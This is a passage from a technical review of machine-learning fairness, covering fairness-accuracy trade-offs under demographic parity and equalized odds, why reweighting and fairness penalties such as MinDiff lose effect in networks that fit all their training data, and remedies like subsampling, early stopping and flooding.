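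The cheapest way to close a gap is to start with decisions near 50% and work outwards. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, give the best cut-offs for demographic parity when the classifier can use each person's group:

$$\frac{1}{2} \pm \frac{\lambda}{2\pi_a}$$

Here $\pi_a$ is group $a$'s share of the population, and $\lambda$ rises as the fairness limit gets stricter. The cut-off goes up for the group with more positive predictions and down for the other. It moves further for the smaller group, because changing that group's rate of positive predictions by one percentage point reverses fewer decisions. If women make up 58% of the images and men 42%, then when the women's cut-off rises from 50% to 60%, the men's falls from 50% to about 36%.

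Menon and Williamson also show that, for demographic parity gaps, each further step towards fairness reduces accuracy by at least as much as the one before. In one of their examples, every true probability is 0 or 1, so each reversed decision reduces accuracy by the same amount. In another, the probabilities change gradually from person to person, and the first reversals reduce accuracy only slightly.

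A better-informed model doesn't always lose more accuracy. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, with 75 positives in the first and 25 in the second. A crude model gives everyone in the first group a 75% chance of being positive and everyone in the second a 25% chance. It accepts the whole first group, rejects the whole second group and is 75% accurate. Demographic parity reduces that to 50%. A finer model identifies 50 certain positives in the first group and 50 certain negatives in the second, and gives everyone else a 50% chance. It is also 75% accurate, but it can accept half of each group without losing accuracy, because it only has to change decisions about people with a 50% chance. The loss depends on how many decisions have to be reversed and how confident the model was in them.

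### The limit for a perfect classifier

For a perfect classifier $2p-1$ is 1, so every reversal turns a right answer into a wrong one. How many reversals demographic parity requires depends on the base rates. Let $b_0$ and $b_1$ be the two groups' base rates, $s_0$ and $s_1$ their shares of the population, and $r$ the rate at which both groups receive the positive prediction. If 68% of a group is positive and the classifier accepts only 50%, it must be wrong about at least 18% of the group. In general, a group's error rate is at least $|b_k - r|$, which gives

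$$\text{error} \ \ge\ s_0|b_0 - r| + s_1|b_1 - r| \ \ge\ \min(s_0, s_1)\,|b_0 - b_1|$$

A perfect classifier can reach this minimum by leaving the larger group alone and changing decisions only in the smaller one.

Tan and colleagues list group shares of 58.3% and 41.7% for CelebA. With the base-rate gap of 0.33 that Alabdulmohsin and Lucic report for the "attractive" task, the minimum error under exact parity is 0.42 × 0.33, or about 14 percentage points, so no classifier that meets exact parity on this task can be more than about 86% accurate. With the 40-point gap that other researchers found, the minimum error is about 17 points. The four networks lost between 5 and 8 points of accuracy, so the loss could grow considerably as models improve. Allowing a parity gap of 10 points would reduce the minimum error from 14 points to about 10.

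Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the gap in their base rates, so at least one group has an error rate of half the gap or more. This holds for any architecture or training method, including methods that train a network to remove group information from its features.

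Their theorem weights both groups equally, whereas overall accuracy gives more weight to the larger one. In the 14-point solution, the classifier contradicts the labels for 33% of men and no women. Splitting the errors evenly would give each sex a 16.5% error rate and lower overall accuracy by about 2.5 more points. If the smaller group were only 1% of the population, the minimum overall loss would be a third of a point, but the classifier would still have to misclassify 33% of that group to achieve it.

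### Equalized odds works differently

A perfect classifier already satisfies equalized odds, so it loses no accuracy to the rule. Hardt and colleagues consider this a major advantage and say the rule gets easier to meet as a classifier becomes more accurate. In their view, the rule also gives decision-makers a reason to collect better data, because it makes them bear more of the burden of poor predictions.

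The table compares the invented classifier from the introduction with a cruder one that uses only the person's group and with a perfect one. All three sort the same two groups of 100 people, with base rates of 60% and 30%. The accuracies after debiasing are the best that each classifier can achieve using its yes-or-no output, the person's group and some randomization.

| | Group only | Invented classifier | Perfect classifier |
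|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before debiasing | 65% | 85% | 100% |
| Accuracy under demographic parity | 55% | 72.4% | 85% |
| Accuracy lost | 10 points | 12.6 points | 15 points |
| Accuracy under equalized odds | 55% | 78.6% | 100% |
| Accuracy lost | 10 points | 6.4 points | 0 points |

For demographic parity, the invented classifier has to close a gap of 34 points. It loses the fewest correct answers by rejecting, at random, 34 of the 62 people it accepted in group 0. It was right about 87% of those 62, so each reversal loses 0.74 correct answers on average. The perfect classifier needs only 30 reversals, but each one loses a full correct answer.

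To satisfy equalized odds, the hypothetical classifier has to reject, at random, a fifth of the people it accepted in group 0 and accept, also at random, one in fifteen of those it rejected in group 1. Both groups then have a true-positive rate of 72% and a false-positive rate of 16%.

The accuracy lost to equalized odds doesn't always fall as models improve. Hardt and colleagues show that the group the model predicts worst limits the accuracy possible under this rule, because both groups must end up with the same true and false positive rates. If a larger model is better only on the group that was already easier to predict, its accuracy before debiasing rises but its accuracy afterwards may not change, so the loss grows. This could matter in practice, since the larger models in Tan and colleagues' tests didn't consistently do better on the worst-off group.

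### Why the better-informed model still ends up ahead

Accuracy after debiasing rises from left to right in the table under both rules. It can't fall, because each classifier can be made to match the one to its left. An engineer could make the perfect classifier behave like the invented one by adding random errors. In group 0, it would answer "yes" to a random 90% of the true positives and a random 20% of the true negatives. The engineer could then apply the invented classifier's parity rule and get 72.4% accuracy. Other ways of achieving parity with the perfect classifier are more accurate, but this one guarantees at least 72.4%.

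The same argument applies to a small and a large model if the small model's score adds no information about the label once the large model's score and the person's group are known. For each person, the engineer randomly draws a small-model score from those of people in the same group with the same large-model score, then applies the small model's fair rule to it. On average, the resulting decisions are as accurate and as fair as the small model's, so the best fair rule for the large model must be at least as accurate.

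Hardt and colleagues use this kind of random substitution to prove that if a score equals the true probability, an engineer can build the best fair classifier from the score and the group, without the original features. Their proof covers any fairness rule that depends only on the decision, the label and the group, including both rules in the table.

In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) measure how well a group's positives and negatives can be told apart with Chernoff information, which approximates how low the error can go. They show that adding a feature never reduces Chernoff information, and increases it only if the feature carries information about the label that the existing features don't.

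Higher accuracy alone doesn't guarantee that imitation is possible, because a large model could be right more often and still be worse at identifying borderline cases. This may be why the pretrained ResNet50 fell behind the pretrained MobileNet in the CelebA tests.

### Conditions for the argument

The engineer needs to know each person's group when the decision is made. Menon and Williamson show that without that information, the best rule also requires an estimate of the probability that the person belongs to each group, and it adjusts the cut-off for each person. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends this kind of adjustment to several sensitive attributes at once.

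The scores also need to be close to the true probabilities. If a model is right only 80% of the time when its confidence is 95%, reversing those decisions loses 60 correct answers per hundred, but an engineer relying on the scores would expect to lose 90 and may reverse the wrong decisions. For equalized odds, Hardt and colleagues limit how much extra error can come from using the model's score instead of the ideal one. They compare the share of people above each possible cut-off under the two scores, separately for each combination of group and label. If the shares never differ by more than 1 percentage point, the extra error is at most about 2.8 points.

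Calibration isn't enough by itself, though. A model that gives everyone their group's base rate is perfectly calibrated and nearly useless.

Finally, there must be enough data to set the cut-offs. This is usually less of a problem than having enough to train the model, because there are few cut-offs to learn, but it can still be difficult for small groups. In Sharma and colleagues' analysis, the possible error in a group's estimated cut-off grows as the group gets smaller and shrinks as the sample gets larger.

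The best practical evidence that these conditions can hold is that threshold adjustment succeeded in Cruz and Hardt's census tests. To compare methods fairly, they invented "unprocessing", which takes a model trained to be fair and chooses the group cut-offs that make it as accurate as possible, ignoring fairness. The resulting accuracy shows how good the model's underlying scores are. On three of the five main datasets, the most accurate model after unprocessing came from a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt infer that the method helped there by producing better scores, which an engineer could then adjust like any others.

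Their study tested equalized odds, so it supports the claim that better models stay ahead after debiasing, but not the claim that they lose more to demographic parity. It also evaluated only yes-or-no decisions. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) tested the same threshold tool on one of the census tasks, predicting public health insurance coverage. With two groups, the tool's decisions were about as accurate as an untreated model's, at roughly 79%. But the score for how well its outputs ranked people, where 50% is chance, fell from 81% to about 70%. One of the training penalties did not lower this score. Someone who needs a ranking or a probability may therefore be better off with another method.

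None of this shows how much of a particular model's loss was avoidable. Sharma and colleagues' method could help, because it estimates the best possible trade-off between accuracy and fairness from probabilities and group membership alone. On synthetic data and the Adult income dataset, they generally found a gap between this estimate and the results of existing methods. Researchers could apply the method to models of different sizes to separate the loss that the task makes unavoidable from the loss caused by poor scores or a poor debiasing method.

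### What if the labels are biased?

All of these calculations count a prediction as wrong when it contradicts the label. If the labels are themselves unfair, some of the predictions counted as wrong are correcting that unfairness. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) calls the trade-off tautological then, because it sets fairness against past unfairness. Wick and colleagues had argued something similar in *Unlocking fairness*. According to *How to be fair?* (2024), they added increasing amounts of bias to a dataset, trained models on the biased data and tested them on both the biased and the fair versions. They concluded that the trade-off between accuracy and fairness is a false notion.

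If the recorded base rates differ by 33 points but the true ones are equal, a classifier that predicts the true labels perfectly satisfies demographic parity and loses no accuracy. If the true rates differ by 10 points, the minimum loss with CelebA's group shares is about 4 points, compared with 14 for the recorded gap.

Dutta and colleagues make a different argument that people sometimes group with this one. They assume that the labels are correct but the features are less informative for a disadvantaged group. In their example, unqualified people score an average of 1 on an exam in the disadvantaged group and 0 in the other, while qualified people average 4 in both. Every set of scores has a standard deviation of 1, and half of each group is qualified. The most accurate pass mark is 2.5 for the disadvantaged group, which fails 6.7% of its qualified people, and 2 for the other group, which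 fails 2.3%. Lowering the disadvantaged group's pass mark to 2 equalizes these rates but raises that group's overall error from 6.7% to 9.1%. If unqualified people averaged 0 in both groups, 2 would be the most accurate pass mark for both.

They prove that an "ideal" distribution of this kind always exists, in which the fair classifier is also the most accurate. As they acknowledge, however, many distributions may qualify, and the theorem doesn't establish which of them, if any, describes an unbiased world. They suggest choosing the one closest to the observed data, which is a reasonable convention but not evidence about the real bias.

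*How to be fair?* responds more directly to Wick and colleagues and argues that the result depends on the kind of bias. Label bias means some people have the wrong label. Selection bias means the labels are right but the sample is skewed, for instance because successful applicants from one group are missing. In the experiments, reweighting the data corrected for selection bias but not label bias. So an engineer can't assume that a given fairness method will recover the accuracy hidden by biased data.

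Few real datasets have the two sets of labels needed to test this objection. Defrance and colleagues used one that has both people's guesses about 856 students' school results and the actual results. They trained models on the guesses, and the fairer models were less accurate when tested on the guesses, as usual, but more accurate when tested on the actual results. The methods that had looked best on the guesses did worse on the actual results. This is good evidence that the choice of labels can reverse the conclusion, but it comes from one small dataset, and the actual results may contain some bias too.

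The objection is weaker when the label records an event, such as whether someone repaid a loan. Hardt and colleagues argue that a perfect prediction of such an outcome can hardly count as discriminatory. Even then, the data can be skewed. In the credit-default test, debiasing raised accuracy because the researchers had biased only the training data.

Biased labels also weaken the argument that larger models stay ahead. If a large model has learned the labelers' prejudices more precisely than a small one has, then after debiasing it could be more accurate on the recorded labels but less accurate on the true ones. CelebA's "attractive" task can't be used to check this, because attractiveness has no true label. The 14-point drop in accuracy on that task is a drop in agreement with the labeling company's staff.

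## Reweighting minority groups in networks that fit all their training data

Reweighting, which gives small groups more weight during training, appears to scale much worse than threshold adjustment. Sagawa and colleagues found that it greatly helped small models but did almost nothing for models large enough to fit every training example.

### The two experiments

Reweighting minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{\hat{p}_{g_i}}\, \ell\big(w; (x_i, y_i)\big)$$

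where $\ell$ is the ordinary loss, $w$ stands for the model's parameters and $\hat{p}_{g_i}$ is the share of the training data in example $i$'s group. On CelebA's hair color task, the training set has 71,629 dark-haired women and 1,387 blond men, so each blond man counts about 52 times as much as each dark-haired woman. In total, all four groups count equally.

For CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues trained a small convolutional network, ResNet10, and varied the width of its layers from 1 to 96. The other dataset was Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto forests, lakes and oceans. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background is the spurious cue. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. In the test set, each kind of bird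 appears equally often on both backgrounds.

Each Waterbirds model was a logistic regression trained on up to 10,000 random combinations of the features that a frozen, pretrained ResNet-18 extracted from each image. Larger models used more of these combinations, which gave them more capacity to memorize but no extra information about the image.

The table gives error on the worst group in the test data.

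| | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Best small model, reweighted | 25.6% (width 1) | 26.6% (90 random features) |
| Models with zero training error, reweighted | above 60% | 42.4% at best |
| Ordinary training, any size | above 50% | about 44% |

Average test error fell as the reweighted models grew, so it didn't reveal the increase in worst-group error. The worst group for the large networks was blond men. CelebA's test set contains only 180 of them, but an error above 60% means more than 108 mistakes, so chance can't plausibly explain an increase that large.

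The last row matters most for the question of scale. Without reweighting, models did badly on the worst group at every size, so size didn't make them noticeably more biased. But reweighting helped much less in models large enough to fit all their training data. On Waterbirds, it cut worst-group error by about 17 points in the best small model and by about 2 points in the best model that fit all the data. On CelebA, it cut the error by at least 24 points at width 1 and apparently not at all once training error reached zero.

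### Memorizing the exceptions

A small model that relied on the background would misclassify the 240 Waterbirds training images in which the background is misleading. Reweighting increases the loss from those mistakes, so the model has to learn something about the birds. A large model can instead rely on the background for most images and memorize the 240 exceptions, which also gives zero training error. But memorizing one image of a duck in a forest doesn't help the model classify another.

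A large model could fit the training data just as well by learning to recognize the birds and memorizing the examples it still got wrong. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that training tends to produce the solution that requires less memorization, and they tested this on simulated data.

Each of their 3,000 simulated examples had 100 "core" features, which depended on the label, and 100 spurious features, which depended on an attribute that matched the label 90% of the time. The core features were much noisier. Averaging all 100 of them gives the wrong label for about 16% of examples, so a model that used only these would have to memorize roughly 480. The spurious features reveal the attribute almost perfectly, so a model that used only those would have to memorize just the 300 exceptions. (This is a rough count, since a model can use both.)

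As expected from the count, larger models did worse here. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while very large ones levelled off at around 55%. When the attribute matched the label only half the time, a model using it would have had to memorize 1,500 examples, and the large models did better on the worst group than any of the small ones. Large models also did best when Sagawa and colleagues replaced the spurious features with pure noise. Larger models did worse only when the exceptions were rare and the spurious features were at least as informative as the core ones.

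*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) provides some evidence that real deep networks behave this way. It reports that a small portion of a network's neurons memorizes examples from minority groups, which produces high training accuracy but poor test accuracy on those groups.

### The linear theory

To prove that the mechanism can work, Sagawa and colleagues analyzed a linear classifier with one core feature, one spurious feature and $N$ noise features. When $N$ is large, each training example has a noise pattern nearly at right angles to all the others. The classifier can therefore correct its answer on one example by putting weight on that example's pattern, which barely changes any other prediction.

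Many such classifiers fit the data perfectly. Logistic regression without regularization tends toward the one with the smallest squared weights, $\|w\|^2$, among those that classify every example correctly by a fixed margin. Each memorized example adds to $\|w\|^2$, so this preference works against memorization. For some classifier that ignores the core feature, and for every classifier that ignores the spurious one, they prove respectively that

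$$\|w_{\text{spurious}}\|^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|w_{\text{core}}\|^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

Here $n_{\min}$ is the number of exceptions, $n$ is the number of training examples, $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ is the overall strength of the noise features, and the $\gamma$s are constants. If exceptions are a small enough part of the data, the spurious solution has the smaller weights. The full theorem also covers classifiers that mix the two features. Worst-group error is at least two thirds when there are enough noise features, whereas a reweighted classifier without noise features can get below one quarter, given unlimited data.

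The theorem assumes extreme conditions. Exceptions can make up at most 1 in 2,001 examples, compared with about 1 in 20 images in Waterbirds. There must also be at least 100 exceptions, so the dataset must have more than 200,000 examples. The spurious feature must be almost free of noise. The theorem therefore shows that the effect is possible, but not how large a model has to be before it appears in practice.

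Sagawa and colleagues also acknowledge that a real network might rely on a spurious feature for a different reason, such as its being simpler to learn. Label noise could also matter, because if many of CelebA's "blond men" aren't blond, a network that fits all its training data has to memorize those images whichever feature it uses.

### Why the weights lose their effect

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, had already noticed that weighting some examples more heavily can lose its effect as training continues. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, this strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, most of the weightings gave results indistinguishable from those with no weighting.

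A short calculation shows why. Let $m$ be an example's margin, meaning its score in favor of the correct label. When $m$ is large, the logistic loss is close to $e^{-m}$, and giving the example a weight $q$ changes this to

$$q\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln q)}$$

A weight of 52 therefore has the same effect as lowering the margin by $\ln 52$, or about 4. That is a large change when typical margins are around 5, but trivial when they are in the hundreds. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep reducing the loss by making all its scores larger, so the example weights gradually become irrelevant. A linear classifier ends up at the boundary with the widest margin, which depends on where the examples lie and not on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) formalize this in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

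Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the result to methods that change the weights during training, such as group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which shifts weight toward whichever group currently has the highest loss. The proof is simple for a linear model with squared loss, because every training step adds a linear combination of the training inputs to the parameters. If there are more parameters than examples and no input is a linear combination of the others, exactly one such combination fits all the labels. Training therefore reaches the same solution whatever the weights are, although they affect the path it takes.

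Zhai and colleagues proved a similar result for very wide neural networks. They also showed that a penalty on large parameters (L2 regularization) changes this result only if it is strong enough to stop the network from fitting its training data. Their theory assumes that training continues indefinitely, and it covers a kind of very wide network that may not represent ordinary ones.

L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, restored some of the weights' effect in Byrd and Lipton's tests, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, did not. Strong L2 also lowered worst-group error in Sagawa and colleagues' large reweighted models but raised average error, and a small network still had the lowest worst-group error on CelebA. Byrd and Lipton couldn't explain why networks with batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers, still responded to the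 weights after 1,000 passes through the training data.

Stopping early may be the more practical remedy. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT, the most heavily weighted versions took over 100 passes through the data to settle, while engineers usually stop after three or four. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied this early period in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* by training a small network on images of four digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. With ordinary training, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183. With reweighting, it had learned all four fairly evenly by step 70. So reweighting can still help a large network if training stops before the effect fades.

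Another option is to change the loss. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proposes losses that shrink as a power of the margin, for example $1/m^2$. A weight of 16 then gives $16/m^2 = 1/(m/4)^2$, which has the same effect as dividing the margin by four, and this effect doesn't fade as the scores grow.

Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, give a reason to doubt that a new loss can solve the problem in general. They study linear classifiers trained on two groups in which the spurious feature is linked to the label with different strengths. They prove that in some versions of this problem, any method that fits all the training data with some margin will, with 99% probability, have an error of at least 50% at some strength of the link. There is a classifier that fits the data and ignores the spurious feature, but there are too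 few examples for any method to reliably tell it apart from the others that fit.

In the same setting, Wald and colleagues succeed with a method that doesn't fit all its training data. They train one classifier per group on half the data, then use the other half to choose how to combine the two classifiers, subject to equality of opportunity. The second step learns only two numbers, so it can't memorize the data. On Waterbirds, a fairness penalty in ordinary training stopped working at about 1,000 random features, where the model began to fit all its training data. A version of the two-step method reduced the gap in false-negative rates by 20% on average, regardless of the number of features. The theorem rules out a general guarantee for methods that fit all their training data, though such a method could still do well on a particular dataset.

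### Discarding examples instead

Sagawa and colleagues had more success with subsampling, which balances the groups by discarding examples at random. This left 5,548 of CelebA's 162,770 training images and 224 of Waterbirds' 4,795. When trained on these subsets, larger models did better both on average and on the worst group. On CelebA, a large subsampled network had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted one.

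Reweighting examples and discarding majority-group examples both balance the groups, but only discarding changes which examples the network has to fit. In the balanced simulated data, the spurious attribute is wrong for half the examples, so a model that relied on it would have to memorize that half. A model that relied on the core features would have to memorize only about 16% of the examples.

Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, offer a geometric explanation. The widest-margin boundary depends on the most extreme examples, and a larger sample usually contains more extreme ones. If two classes each follow a bell curve on a single feature, the most extreme of 1,387 examples typically lies about 3.3 standard deviations from the class average, and the most extreme of 71,629 about 4.3. The boundary falls midway between the two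 classes' extremes, so it moves about half a standard deviation toward the smaller class and misclassifies more of it. Equal sample sizes remove the shift. Chaudhuri and colleagues also prove that discarding data wouldn't help if the feature had a hard upper and lower limit, because both samples would reach nearly the same extremes.

Subsampling lowers average accuracy. On CelebA, the large subsampled network had an average error of 11.1%, compared with 4.6% for the best network with ordinary training. But the small reweighted network had 11.3%, so subsampling was the better debiasing method on both measures. Subsampling can also leave too little data when a group is very small. For Waterbirds, it left 224 images, which were enough to train a logistic regression on pretrained features but would probably be far too few to train a deep network from scratch.

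The advantage over reweighting may also depend on how carefully engineers tune the training. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which reviews this literature, cites later work in which the two approaches were competitive on common benchmarks. But LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, point out that Idrissi and colleagues, who ran a leading study of this kind, tuned their settings extensively using group labels. LaBonte's team found that with standard settings and long training, giving more weight to the rarer class on CelebA ended up no better than doing nothing.

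### Larger pretrained models

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, found that larger models do no harm to the worst group and sometimes help it, which seems to contradict Sagawa and colleagues' conclusion. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet-152 had a worst-group error about 18% lower than a pretrained ResNet-18. Larger pretrained BERT models also did better on MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and words such as "never" are the spurious cue. Size made no real difference on CelebA, or on any of the datasets when models were trained from scratch.

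However, Pham and colleagues used only ordinary training, and Sagawa and colleagues hadn't found that size hurt ordinary training either. The papers don't conflict about reweighting, because only Sagawa and colleagues tested it.

The two studies disagree on whether larger models do better on Waterbirds without debiasing, probably because they enlarged the models in different ways. Sagawa and colleagues added random combinations of the same ResNet-18 features, whereas Pham and colleagues switched to larger pretrained networks, which probably had better features. When Pham and colleagues repeated the random-feature experiment with ordinary training, worst-group error stayed at around 50% beyond 1,000 features. This suggests that the improvement in their larger networks came from better pretraining and that extra capacity alone did little.

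Making a model larger is still a poor substitute for debiasing it. Pham and colleagues list worst-group accuracies of 39.5% on Waterbirds and 58.4% on CelebA for ordinary training. They quote 84.6% and 88.3% from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues for group DRO with strong regularization. The training set-ups differed, but hardly enough to explain gaps of 30 to 45 points. Pham and colleagues recommend group DRO when group labels are available.

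LaBonte and colleagues ran the closest test of debiasing on pretrained models of increasing size. They fine-tuned models with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters, without early stopping. They balanced the classes (blond and not blond, for example) instead of the groups, so they needed no group labels. With a suitable balancing method, worst-group accuracy rose with size, by up to 12 points among models that fit all their training data and up to 40 points among models that didn't. Without balancing, or with the wrong method, it stayed flat or fell. Debiasing therefore helped the larger models more in these tests, even though some of them fit all their training data.

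The best method depended on the dataset. Discarding examples worked best on CelebA, where the only very small group, blond men, belongs to the smaller class and so loses no images. It did harm on Waterbirds, because cutting the landbirds down to the number of waterbirds leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water. It worked better there to discard landbirds only until they outnumbered waterbirds two to one and then show the model waterbirds more often, which reached a worst-group accuracy of 81.1%.

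The benefit of size also depended on the type of network. When LaBonte and colleagues reran Pham and colleagues' ResNet experiments with balanced classes, larger models improved much more on Waterbirds than they had without balancing. On CelebA, balancing raised worst-group accuracy considerably, but larger ResNets still did no better than smaller ones, while ConvNeXt-V2, a newer design, improved with size.

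## Fairness penalties added to the training loss

Another way to debias a model during training is to add a penalty to the loss that grows with the difference between groups. If the penalty compares the groups' errors, it can stop working in large networks, because they can fit their training data with no errors, which makes the penalty zero.

### How a penalty vanishes

The penalized loss has the form

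$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{fair}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ is the ordinary average loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{fair}}$ measures the difference between groups in the training data, and $\lambda$ sets how much that difference counts. Error rates change in jumps, which gives training no slope to follow, so researchers use smooth substitutes. One of several that Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, tested is the difference in average loss:

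$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\,|\mathcal{L}_{\text{women}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{men}}|$$

This is a form of reweighting. If women make up 58% of the images and have the higher loss, the total equals $(0.58+\lambda)\mathcal{L}_{\text{women}} + (0.42-\lambda)\mathcal{L}_{\text{men}}$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the women's weight rises to 0.78 and the men's falls to 0.22. Above $\lambda = 0.42$, the men's weight is negative, so while the women's loss is still higher, training can lower the total by making predictions about men worse.

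Once a network fits every training label with near certainty, both groups' losses are close to zero, and so is the difference between them. Any such network minimizes the total loss, however large the penalty weight $\lambda$ is. The same is true of penalties based on equality of opportunity or equalized odds. These penalties can influence early training, but a fair solution and an unfair one receive nearly the same penalty once both fit the data.

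### MinDiff on networks of increasing width

Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, tested this with MinDiff, a penalty included in the responsible AI toolkit of Google's TensorFlow software. MinDiff compares the network's outputs for the two groups, using only people whose true label is positive:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fair}} = \text{MMD}\big(f(X) \mid A=0, Y=1;\ \ f(X) \mid A=1, Y=1\big)$$

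Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they match. On CelebA's hair color task, the penalty compares blond men with blond women. Veldanda and colleagues measured the gap between the two groups' false-negative rates, which is the same size as the gap between their true-positive rates.

They trained 18-layer ResNets with between 1 and 64 channels in the first block and proportionally more in later blocks. The interpolation threshold was at width 11. The table compares ordinary training with the heaviest penalty they tried, $\lambda = 1.5$, averaged over ten runs.

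| Width | Gap, no penalty | Gap, MinDiff | Test error, no penalty | Test error, MinDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48.8 points | 37.1 points | 4.7% | 5.5% |
| 7 | 47.4 points | 43.1 points | 5.1% | 5.5% |
| 9 | 44.8 points | 42.4 points | 5.3% | 5.5% |
| 13 | 42.8 points | 43.1 points | 5.5% | 5.7% |
| 19 | 44.0 points | 41.3 points | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| 64 | 42.5 points | 41.6 points | 5.0% | 5.4% |

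MinDiff removed about 12 points of bias at width 5 and 1 point at width 64. The 1-point reduction is well within the margin of error. The training curves fit the explanation. After about 20,000 of the 48,000 training steps, the large network's prediction loss and its gap on the training data had both reached zero.

However, the effect had mostly disappeared before the threshold. At widths 7 and 9, where the networks still made training errors, the gap fell by only 4 and 2 points, with margins of about 4 points on the MinDiff figures. Most of the contrast therefore comes from width 5. MinDiff may have faded early because it depends only on images of blond people, so it could weaken once a network has memorized most of the 1,387 blond men, even if it still gets other images wrong. MinDiff also had only a limited effect at every size in the table, leaving 37 points of bias even at width 5.

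Veldanda and colleagues found a similar pattern on Waterbirds, where the threshold was 400 random features. Increasing $\lambda$ reduced the gap substantially in smaller models and had no effect in larger ones.

### Keeping the training loss above zero

If the penalty disappears because the network fits its training data too well, preventing that should restore it. Veldanda and colleagues tried early stopping, weight decay (L2 regularization) and flooding, which replaces the prediction loss with

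$$\mathcal{L}'_{\text{pred}} = |\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} - b| + b$$

Flooding changes nothing while the loss is above the flood level $b$. Once the loss drops below $b$, the slope reverses and the next training step raises the loss again. At $b = 0.1$, the network settles at an average loss of about 0.1, the loss it would have if it gave every correct label a probability of about 90%. The two groups' outputs can still differ at that loss, so MinDiff continues to have an effect.

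To compare the results, the team chose separate cut-offs for men and women so that the false-negative gap was at most 10 points, and then measured accuracy after debiasing as test error.

| Training | Width 5 | Width 19 | Width 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 5.92% | 6.51% | 5.76% |
| MinDiff | 6.36% | 6.54% | 6.07% |
| MinDiff, weight decay 0.001 | 5.82% | 6.53% | 5.08% |
| MinDiff, weight decay 0.1 | 6.15% | 5.82% | 6.57% |
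| MinDiff, early stopping | 6.37% | 5.63% | 4.70% |
| MinDiff, flooding at 0.1 | 6.30% | 5.25% | 4.67% |

With flooding or early stopping, the widest network made fewer errors than any version of the narrowest one, although it had made slightly more under ordinary training (5.0%, compared with 4.7% at width 5). In this sense, the large networks were fairer than the small ones once the team had regularized them.

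It is less clear how much of the improvement came from MinDiff. Without regularization, cut-offs alone did at least as well as MinDiff plus cut-offs at all three widths. The main comparison also does not include flooding or early stopping without MinDiff, and either might have reduced errors by itself. There is some evidence that the penalty helped, because with early stopping at width 64, error fell from 5.45% to 4.70% as $\lambda$ rose from 0.5 to 1.5.

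The results depended heavily on the settings. At width 64, the stronger weight decay gave a worse result than no regularization. Early stopping was also worse than no regularization, with an error of 6.80%, when it was based on the total validation loss instead of the prediction loss. On Waterbirds, early stopping and weight decay worked well, but flooding helped only a little. On both datasets, smaller batches helped only near the interpolation threshold. An engineer who wants to use MinDiff on a large network would therefore have to search for a suitable regularizer on each new dataset.

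### Why demographic parity is an exception

Veldanda and colleagues point out that their argument doesn't apply to demographic parity. Even perfect predictions violate it when the groups' base rates differ. In CelebA's training set, roughly 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so a network that has memorized everyone's hair color has a parity gap of about 22 points. Its MinDiff penalty is zero, but a parity penalty would still be positive.

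This doesn't guarantee that the penalty works. To keep it smooth, researchers usually compare the groups' average predicted probabilities instead of the network's decisions, so the penalty can be small even when the decisions differ widely between groups. Suppose 68% of women and 28% of men have the label "attractive". A network could give a probability of 83% to the women with that label and 0% to the other women, and 100% to the men with it and 40% to the other men. The average is then about 56% for women and 57% for men, so the penalty is almost zero. But with a cut-off at 50%, every decision matches its label, so the parity gap is still 40 points.

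A light penalty may not even change the probabilities. While women's average is the higher one, the part of the loss that depends on $p$, the predicted probability for a woman labeled "attractive", is proportional to

$$-\ln p + \frac{\lambda}{\pi}\,p$$

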